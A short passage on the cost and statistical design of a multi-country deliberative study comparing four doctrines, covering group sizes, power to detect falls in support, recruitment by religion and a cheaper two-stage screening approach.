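Comparing doctrines is more expensive, because every group in every country has to be large enough to analyse separately. Four doctrines in five countries, with 250 people in each group, would require 5,000 participants, about three times as many as took part in Stanford's four-country forum. Splitting each group for the question about power would leave 125 people in each condition. Groups of that size would usually be enough to detect a fall in support from 80 per cent to 64, but often not a fall to 70. The organisers would also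 have to recruit by religion and find the same participants again a year later. They could save money by first running a short survey on many rules, then putting only those with broad support through the full study.
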